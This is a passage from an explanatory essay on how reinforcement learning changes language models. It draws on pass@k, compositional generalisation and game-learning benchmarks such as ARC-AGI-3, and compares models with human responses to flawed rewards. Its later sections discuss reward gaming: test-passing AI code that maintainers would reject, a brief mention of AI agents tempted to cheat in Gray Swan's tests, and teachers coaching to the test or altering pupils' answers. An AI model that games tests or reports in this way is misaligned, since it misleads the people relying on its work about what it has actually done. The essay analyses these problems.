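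Huan's measurements support the idea less clearly. The SFT models' token probabilities had moved much further from the base model than the RL model's had. The team also tracked the average position of each model's internal activity along its two main directions of variation. On mathematics, the RL model had shifted by 8.5 units and the two SFT models by about 20. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the RL model had shifted by 36.9 and the SFT model in the table above by 38.2, even though these two models' scores differed most on those tasks. This measure of distance evidently doesn't capture whatever harmed performance.

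### Features that the models share

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for more specific changes. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on identical data and compared their internal activity with a sparse crosscoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe the activity of several models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature $k$, the crosscoder also learns how strongly the feature contributes to each model's activity. With $w_k$ as the size of that contribution, the score

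$$\frac{w_k^{\text{trained}}}{w_k^{\text{base}} + w_k^{\text{trained}}}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models share and near 1 for one that only the trained model has.

Most features scored near 0.5 under both methods. SFT quickly added many highly specialised features, which then stayed much the same. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

Shi and colleagues then selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right. For each kind of task, they listed the features that were more active in the RL-trained model at the last token of the question, and kept those that appeared on every list. Switching these features off made the RL-trained model worse across tasks, and strengthening them in the base model improved its performance, even on tasks not used to choose the features.

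That is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened and the behaviour changed. It is less certain what the features do. On a five-option test of common sense, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. If the base model was mostly failing to answer in the right form, the features might govern how a model approaches a question and have little to do with reasoning. The larger model scored 77.6% on the same test before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT, so reinforcement learning's 46-point lead over SFT came entirely from forgetting less.

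The base model's improvement also shows that it already had the feature in some form, since turning up a feature can't help a model that lacks it.

### One attempt and a hundred

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

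$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

In a hypothetical test, half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 3%. After reinforcement learning, the figures are 90% and 0.1%.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
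| 100 | 98% | 55% |

The trained model solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt, but far fewer when each gets 100. With 100 attempts, both models solve the easy problems, but the base model is more likely to solve the hard ones because it still occasionally gets them right, which the trained model almost never does.

Training could make a model worse at hard problems it used to solve occasionally, even without penalising a correct answer. If the model has a 3% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt and tries it eight times, all eight attempts fail about 78% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Training still rewards the methods that work on easy problems. If the model starts using those methods on the hard problems too, they displace the rarer method that used to solve them. RLHF reduces the variety of responses in a similar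 way.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their base models on tests of mathematics and programming. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue's team concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without extending the range of problems it can solve.

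*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) cites a similar finding that sampling from a sharpened base model, with no further training, can match or beat reinforcement learning. A model is sharpened by squaring each response's probability and rescaling the results, so that probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%.

But a high pass@k can also come from luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 100 random guesses include the right one almost 10% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. Hou and colleagues report in their review of the dispute that, by this measure, RLVR did extend what the base model could do. They also cite work by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, in which much longer training uncovered strategies that the base model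 could not reach. Yue's results come from models trained with far less reinforcement learning than Beam or Inkling 2 Small, so they may not apply to the largest current runs.

The choice of $k$ also depends on the user. Someone who wants medical advice gets one answer and cannot sort through 100, so raising the chance of a good answer from 3% to 90% is as valuable to them as a new ability. Sharpening is therefore a real improvement whenever answers are hard to check. A mathematician who can use a program to check a million attempts at a proof may prefer the model with the wider range of answers.

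### The barrier at the edge of the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove how hard it can be to go beyond what a base model already does. In their simplified setting, each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, and there are $m$ possible tokens at each position. If the base model produces the correct response with probability $\alpha$, then raising that probability to $1 - \varepsilon$ takes roughly

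$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

graded attempts, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the right token stands out from the wrong ones. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, with 10 options for each. If the base model gets it right 1% of the time, it needs about $1/\alpha = 100$ rollouts to produce a correct response, which is a manageable number. If the base model guesses at random, $1/\alpha$ is $10^{20}$, more rollouts than any laboratory could generate. The barrier comes from grading only the finished response. If the grader instead checks the response after every token, finding each token takes about 10 guesses, so the whole response takes about 200. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, problems that the base model almost never solved stayed unsolved when the grader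 marked only the result, but performance on them improved when it marked every step.

In this theory, training changes only the model's last layer. Most real problems also have more than one correct solution, so a real base model may have several rare ways to succeed. Practice on easier problems might also make success on harder ones less rare. The theory proves that a barrier can exist but does not show where it lies for any particular model.

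The film-quotation test by Clay and colleagues supports its main prediction. They also changed the starting probability by first training some models to produce the quotation more often and others never to produce it. Only the first group then learned from the reward. Occasionally producing the quotation was not always enough. A small model that started at about 0.5% failed, and the one that started at 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps before it learned. Partial credit, as in their mathematics problem, allowed models to learn despite a low starting probability.

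### Combining familiar skills

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar skills or ideas in new ways. For example, someone who understands "jump twice" and "turn left" will understand "jump twice and turn left" without having heard it before. New problems often require a new combination of familiar skills, so a model that could combine its skills freely would have less need to discover new ones.

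Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether models could combine familiar elements in ways kept out of training. They compared models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same models after further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On commands longer than any in training, GRPO raised accuracy from 11.9% to 18.5% for a Llama model and from 18.4% to 22.7% for a Qwen model. On most of the other tests, the gains were between 1 and 4 points. The SFT models' mistakes tended to reproduce combinations that were common in training, and reinforcement learning weakened this tendency. The improvement appeared mostly when models had only one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the SFT models did about as well, which suggests that they could already form many of the new combinations but ranked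 familiar ones above them. The results are therefore further evidence for sharpening, in which reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and here sharpening helped with new problems.

Small tasks are easy to mark, so developers would find it convenient to train skills separately and let the model combine them later. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this plan with data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. In a single-skill task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list 1, 2, 3. A combined task involves a series of insertions and deletions, each acting on the result of the one before. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single-skill tasks and another on combined tasks, for the same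 number of updates.

Training on single steps made the model better at those steps but did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training widened when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting, and it was widest when a task split into branches whose results had to be merged. On these branching tasks, every model was nearly perfect at the separate steps, but the score of the copy trained only on those steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task. Two models from other developers showed the same pattern on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions.

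Small errors add up over a long task, but they cannot fully explain why a model fails at long tasks if it performs each step almost flawlessly. He and colleagues argue that single-step practice also never requires the model to carry forward its own intermediate results and find the right one later, as it must partway through a long task. This counts against the hope that a model that is reliable on short tasks will automatically be able to complete long projects. A pilot study with software tools found preliminary signs of the same pattern in more practical work.

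A model does better if it has practised combining skills. He's team trained models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. The SFT copy, trained on step-by-step worked examples, did well at the trained lengths but deteriorated sharply beyond them. The RL copy held up better, though its accuracy on the branching tasks still fell steeply as they grew longer. The team also cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model to nest one text operation inside another. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to combine skills, but only if the training tasks require it.

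If this holds for larger models, it would support Zhang and Khattab's explanation of why laboratories keep adding environments. It would also limit what variety can achieve, because a million short tasks might cover every skill a job requires without giving the model practice in using those skills together.

### From passing tests to useful work

All these experiments measure transfer with more tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR instead showed test-passing code written by AI to the maintainers of open-source projects, the programmers who decide what goes into the software and have to maintain it. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, in which a solution succeeds if it passes the project's automated tests.

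The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers are inconsistent and also reject some human-written changes that a project had accepted. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. Test suites like these are also the usual grader in RLVR for programming, so the result shows how much of a maintainer's standard such a grader leaves out. But the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, well before the current models, and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. Some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one round of comments.

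Studies of working programmers include the revision that METR's test left out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging about quality, since bad code tends to be reversed. However, the company had made the number of changes a target, and a developer can reach such a target by splitting one change into two.

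A September 2026 article from MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Poor transfer could explain this if models write code that passes tests but then needs a lot of human repair. A shortage of reviewers, or of ideas that users want, could also explain it, and neither would be a fault in what the models learned. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

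## How fast people and models learn something new

A model may fail at a new task at first but learn it quickly, or succeed only after an enormous amount of earlier practice. Sutskever's claim that people learn reliably from little data is about how quickly they learn. To test it, we have to distinguish a language model's learning in the weights from its in-context learning.

### Words heard and tokens read

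Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. At that rate, a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that is more than 100,000 times as much language.

Some of the extra text counted in this ratio taught the model what the child also knows, but much of it taught things the child doesn't know, such as Python, case law and dozens of languages. The child has also had years of sight, touch and conversation, which a word count doesn't measure.

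The competition is a cleaner test of learning language itself, because entrants may use at most 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, which focus on grammar and basic understanding, the 2023 winners beat models trained on trillions of words, so a network doesn't need that much text to learn grammar. But the winners went through the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. They learned from a childlike amount of experience only if rereading doesn't count as extra experience.

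### Two hours of Atari

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned each Atari game from 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester it was compared with had practised each game for about two hours. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learned each game from only 100,000 decisions, also about two hours of play. Its median score across 26 games was 109% of the human benchmark.

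EfficientZero gets more out of each hour because it learns to predict the game. Given a situation and a possible move, its network estimates what will happen next and how many points will follow. Before each real move, it uses these predictions to try out about 50 imagined steps:

$$100{,}000 \times 50 = 5{,}000{,}000$$

At 15 decisions a second, 5 million steps would take about 93 hours to play. During training, the system also replans old moves with its improved predictions, which adds many more imagined steps. It therefore learned from two hours of real play, or from far more than 93 hours if imagined play is included.

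Counting only real attempts makes sense for a robot that can break when it falls. It also suits comparisons with people, because we do not count the moves a chess player imagines as hours of practice. By this measure, EfficientZero shows that deep reinforcement learning does not inherently need weeks of play, although it needs a lot of computation to learn from less.

An adult and a network that play a game for the same number of hours still don't have equal experience, because the adult already knows that ladders are for climbing. Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, and reported in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) that people's time to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Much of the human advantage over a network with random starting parameters therefore comes from earlier learning.

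*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used games that hide this kind of knowledge by showing every object as a coloured square. In one, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. People needed a median of 62 steps for their first win on a level, and a descendant of DQN needed 23,940. A newer version of EfficientZero first practised on three easier warm-up levels that the researchers had designed for each game. Without counting that practice, it was much closer to people, with a median of 386 steps in the same game and 145 in a game about chasing birds, where people needed 124. When the researchers counted the practice, its learning times were at least as far from people's as those of DQN's descendant.

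Slow learning may not matter to a developer with a fast simulator, so it is a problem mainly where none exists. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran simple games at just over a million decisions a second on one machine with four GPUs. Each second covered about five hours of play at 60 frames per second.

### Games without instructions

A trained language model brings a great deal of knowledge to a new game, as an adult does, and has to learn the game without changing its parameters. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of AI, built ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games, to compare people and models on unfamiliar games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

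The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains. If a model completes a level in $a$ actions, and the median among people who completed it is $h$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

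In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. Evaluators stop a model once it has taken five times the median human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Scores this low mean the models hardly got past the easy opening levels. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

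The 100% means that each game was completed by at least two people, not that a typical person completes them all. In the 25 public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Some may not have tried very hard, since they received a flat fee of about $130 and only $5 more for each game they completed. The median failed attempt lasted about six minutes, although players had at least twenty.

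### From under 1% to 99.9%

Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores in two setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

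In the standard setup, the model's written reply carries over to the next turn but its hidden reasoning does not. In the other setup, OpenAI's own software keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it grows long. The odd result in the last row may occur because the model does more of its thinking in the written reply when hidden reasoning is switched off, and the standard setup keeps that reply.

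The parameters are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model can remember. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and thinks a truly general AI should cope with it. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second setup is closer to how people played. The improvement since March is best measured in the standard setup, where the score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, because we don't know how well the March models would have done with their reasoning preserved. Software from Duke University for searching past moves raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but made no difference in another.

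With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so on hard levels Astra was compared with the stronger players. ARC Prize found that once leading models work out the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

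### What the games leave out

The test counts a player's actions but not the thinking between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing happens while the player thinks. A new employee, by contrast, has to work out what colleagues want, and some of them will change their minds. The test also doesn't check whether a player still knows the game a month later.

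It is also unclear how new the games are to a model. ARC Prize keeps the test games private and makes them different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games for training. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, deliberately or not. Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it. If Astra practised on similar games, part of its apparent speed within a session came from slow learning in its weights during training. A person who grew up with video games also benefits from earlier learning, but such practice would make Astra's score a poorer guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

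Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted that Astra seemed to be a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he highlighted the notes the model wrote during play, which recorded objects, positions and rules in algebraic shorthand. He said the key open question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended work.

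### Solving a level and solving it well

*Reason to Play* (May 2026) compared how 32 people and eight open models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families learned games within a session. The models received each game as text, with colour names for objects, and could reread their own earlier reasoning. On the levels they solved, the models needed about as many steps as people did to win for the first time. Of all the systems tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro had the most human-like spread of learning times.

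That measure is kind to weak models, because it leaves out every level they never solved. Qwen3.5-9B had a median of 61 steps, against 73 for people, but it won only 12 of 108 levels. The proportion of levels solved matters just as much, and here the paper gives conflicting figures:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 11% | 50% |
| Strongest model (DeepSeek V3.2) | 65% | 87% |
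| People | 75% | 76% |

The appendix's rates most likely count only levels that a model reached. They are described as including unsolved levels, but they cannot include all of them. The appendix lists a rate of 80% for Qwen3.5-9B in a puzzle game called Bait, which had 18 levels. That would be more than 14 wins, but the model won only 12 levels across all six kinds of game and their variants.

The main text's figures are therefore safer, though not quite fair to the models. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on, so one that got stuck on the third level also lost the remaining six. People moved on after 60 seconds whether they had won or not. The study shows that good open models discovered rules about as fast as people when they succeeded, but not whether they would solve as many levels under the same conditions.

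Botos and colleagues also found that after first winning a level, people needed a median of only 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models replayed the exact route that had worked, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

The people played inside a brain scanner, and the language models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as the deep reinforcement learning agents' internal activity did. The correlations were still small, at 0.1 or below. The researchers recorded the models' activity before the models did any reasoning, so the result concerns how models represent a game, not how they learn it.

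### The best student and the average one

The games in Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players get five or ten attempts at each of 20 games and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. Scores are percentages of the best score known or estimated to be possible:

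| Player | Peak | Average over attempts | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

The researchers compared all the models in software called OpenCode, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own software. They write, correctly, that top-performing people reached higher peaks than any agent, but the top row combines records from different people, possibly 20. For each game, they took the record with the highest peak among 21 to 30 students. Picking the highest of 25 scores also favours good luck, as in the best-of-1,000 example, whereas the agents' peaks are averages over three runs. Even with this advantage, the selected students had a lower average over all attempts than either agent.

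The best agents did far better than the average student on every measure, but this comparison has its own problems. The agents could write and run programs, while the students could not use code or AI tools. The students also had less patience. In a game about predicting a machine's output, the two highest-scoring students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first attempts and none in their last. The researchers could not tell whether these students had lost interest or felt they knew enough.

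One weakness of the agents was that they settled for strategies that partly worked. After one combination failed in a game about combining gems, an agent wrote itself a rule against trying a whole class of others, including one that would have succeeded. In games that stay the same between attempts, the agents' successive attempts were more alike (similarity 0.66) than those of the top three students (0.54). However, the agents' score includes some agents that kept no memory between attempts and so were likely to repeat themselves.

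Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned the rules or only memorised steps, by changing the characters and layouts between attempts while keeping the rules the same. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about feeding a king, a weak model kept serving the first dish on the menu after the menu had changed, while Opus 5 worked out which flavours the king liked and looked for them in each new menu.

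### Getting better with practice

Discovering a hidden rule is different from gradually improving at a game whose rules are known. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, August 2026) studied gradual improvement in Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game in which the player traps a cat with walls. Each game has a mistake that tempts beginners. In Othello, they flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them with few good moves later.

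Thirty-two people each played at least 11 rounds of one of the study's games, and they improved fairly steadily. All 12 players of Four in a Row chose the best move more often by the end, and 10 of the 11 Othello players got better at the moves that mattered most. Four kinds of agent then each played 128 rounds of every game. These agents store lessons from earlier rounds as text and read them before the next. The agents improved for short stretches and then slipped back.

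The agents often wrote down good advice, such as keeping their options open in Othello, but then didn't follow it when choosing a move. Othello strategy is widely discussed online, so a language model could probably have given this advice before its first round, but it had no way to turn the advice into a habit. People form habits through practice, which changes their brains, while an agent with fixed parameters has to find the right note and apply it again every time.

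In the main text, Guo and colleagues do not name the language model behind the agents, so their result may not hold for Astra or Opus 5.5. They also tested only four ways of storing experience. *Learn2Play Bench* suggests this choice matters a lot, since changing only the software around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its peak score from 57.0 to 74.3.

### Where people still learn better

Models do learn worse than people when they learn by updating their weights. A language model trains on vastly more text than a person could ever hear, and reinforcement learning then takes it through thousands of attempts where a student might need a few. The ratio depends on how one counts breadth of knowledge, rereading and imagined play. None of these corrections comes close to closing the whole gap for today's large models, though EfficientZero, a specialised system, has closed it in a narrow setting. Amodei replies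 that developers only have to put a model through this training once. Slow learning may matter less for that reason, but models still learn more slowly than people.

Within a session, the claim no longer holds for small, self-contained games with clear feedback. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player, and the best agents in *Learn2Play Bench* outscored the average student by a wide margin. Exceptional people may still find better strategies in some games.

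A new employee can learn for six months and keep what she has learned. Agents can carry notes from one session to the next, but the August study suggests that notes are a poor substitute for practice. People probably have an advantage over current agents here, but none of these studies measured it by following both over months of real work.

### How much reinforcement learning contributed

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 came while laboratories were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but they were changing other things too. OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

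The best indirect evidence concerns reasoning, which developers usually train with RLVR. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC Prize's original 2019 test. Claude Opus 5, which reasons first, scored 97.5% on that test in July. In *Reason to Play*, switching reasoning off and removing it from the input cut the share of levels DeepSeek V3.2 passed from 65% to 18%.

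These comparisons show that reasoning helps a model learn within a session, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek V3.2 had the same parameters with reasoning on and off. Its training may also have made it dependent on reasoning, which would exaggerate how much it loses when reasoning is off. Some of the ability comes from pre-training, as GPT-3 showed.

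Researchers could directly measure whether reinforcement learning makes a model learn faster by taking checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run, as Højmark and colleagues did for o3, and giving each one the same unfamiliar games. If later checkpoints needed fewer actions, and the run had included no similar games, the training would have made the model a faster learner.

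## How people behave when rewards are flawed

People also work for scores that stand in for the real goal. If they learn to raise the score instead of pursuing the goal as readily as language models do, the problem comes from imperfect rewards in general, not from reinforcement learning. School testing is a useful comparison because researchers have measured transfer by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that their teachers had not prepared them for.

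### A new test, then the old one again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published its schools' scores. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labelled Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national average for the time of year and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

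| Mathematics test | Median school |
|---|---|
| Test C, last official year (1986) | 4.25 |
| Test B, first official year (1987) | 3.7 |
| Test B, fourth official year (1990) | 4.3 |
| Test C, given by the researchers (1990) | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district replaced Test C with Test B, then recovered as schools got used to the new test. But when pupils took Test C again in 1990, they were four months behind the pupils of 1986. The 1990 pupils had not necessarily learned less mathematics, because they had prepared for Test B, while the 1986 pupils had prepared for Test C. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median pupil ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C.

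Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. The scores differed from the official results by a month at most, so low effort probably explains little of the gap.

The evidence for reading was weaker, and by 1990 the median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both tests. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study covers one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The researchers had promised anonymity because districts thought taking part was politically risky.

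On Test C, the pupils were about average instead of well above it. Their skills did not collapse, unlike those of Chu's fine-tuned navigation models when the answer format changed.

The teachers were the ones responding to the reward, since eight-year-olds had little reason to care about the district's published scores. The teachers chose what to teach, and Koretz and colleagues infer that they concentrated on material specific to the test. Their role was like that of the developers Sutskever describes, who take their training tasks from the benchmarks. The pupils' results are some evidence that preparing for one kind of test can raise a person's score more than it improves their ability, which Sutskever assumed in his story of two programming students.

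### The Texas miracle

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found a similar gap across a whole state. Texas pupils had to pass the state's test to finish high school, and the scores affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on this test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On a national test that had no consequences for schools, their scores rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, much like in the rest of the country.

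Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test, well above the national trend, though they gained even more on the state test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another team at RAND, the research institute that published the study, had celebrated Texas's progress on the national test. Klein and colleagues reply that the two teams asked different questions and used different data and methods.

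The researchers also gave three other tests, including one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on the state mathematics test were almost unrelated to their averages on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02), although their averages on the three other tests were closely correlated with one another (0.71 to 0.88). For individual pupils, the correlation between the two mathematics tests was 0.46. The state test could therefore still help identify stronger pupils, but it was no use for comparing these schools. This is what one would expect if some schools coached pupils for the state test much more than others. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them. Comparisons of AI models by benchmark score could have the same problem if some developers train for the benchmarks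 more than others.

### Changing the answers

Unlike coaching, altering pupils' answer sheets raises their scores without teaching them anything. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for this kind of cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago, using the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question between 1993 and 2000.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, the next year. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of questions, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In most classes, the two signs were almost unrelated, but suspicious jumps were far more common among classes with the strangest answers. They estimated from this excess that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5%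 of classrooms a year.

In 2002, the school system allowed a retest of more than 100 classes under controlled conditions. The classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average of 14.3, and they lost 16.2 of those points in the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest.

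Teachers cheated more when the stakes were higher. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils with low scores. In a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 1.1 percentage points, as much as the average rate for all classes. Cheating did not change significantly in classes well above average, which were in little danger from the policies. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils had more opportunity to cheat and were about 50% more likely to do so.

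Even so, cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the city's gains, according to The Chicago Reporter's account of the research. Most teachers apparently did not alter answers, though the method misses many milder cases. When Jacob and Levitt simulated changing six answers for half of a class, the method detected it less than 60% of the time. We can't sensibly rank these teachers against the AI agents in Gray Swan's tests, because teachers over a school year and agents during a run face very different temptations.

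### Paying for the part that shows

Teachers can also neglect parts of their pupils' education without cheating, by concentrating on what the test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with a model in which a worker divides effort between tasks and the employer can measure only some of the results.

Let $t_1$ be a teacher's weekly hours on curiosity and writing, which no test measures, and $t_2$ the hours on basic skills, which a test does measure. The teacher receives a fixed wage $w$ and a bonus $\alpha$ for each hour's worth of tested results, and chooses the hours that maximise

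$$w + \alpha t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Here $C$ is the teacher's personal cost of working, which depends only on the total hours. Both kinds of teaching are equally tiring per hour, but only teaching the tested basic skills earns the bonus, so with any bonus at all, the teacher spends every hour on those skills. Without a bonus, the teacher still willingly works some hours and is happy to divide them as the school asks.

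Suppose this teacher willingly works 40 hours without a bonus and would work 10 more with one. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, so let their benefit be $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$.

| Pay | Untested hours | Tested hours | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus, teacher indifferent between the two kinds of teaching | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Bonus, teacher enjoys some of each | 12 | 30 | 19 |

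An indifferent teacher spends 150% more hours on tested skills, and the pupils' benefit falls to zero. A teacher who enjoys both kinds of work might move only eight hours from untested to tested skills and work two extra hours. Test results would still improve a lot, but the pupils would be slightly worse off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and workers can freely shift effort between tasks, even if the employer can measure the other work well. The case for a bonus is stronger when the two tasks support each other. For example, if curious pupils learn arithmetic more easily, a bonus for arithmetic also gives the teacher a reason to encourage curiosity. In Texas, teachers seem to have shifted effort towards the test. Klein and colleagues cite reports from teachers that they spend especially large amounts of class time on test preparation,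 which often leaves less for other subjects.

The proof assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is giving every response the same reward, which teaches the model nothing. Any tendency to do the unmeasured part of a task well must then come from earlier training, and a KL penalty can help preserve it.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

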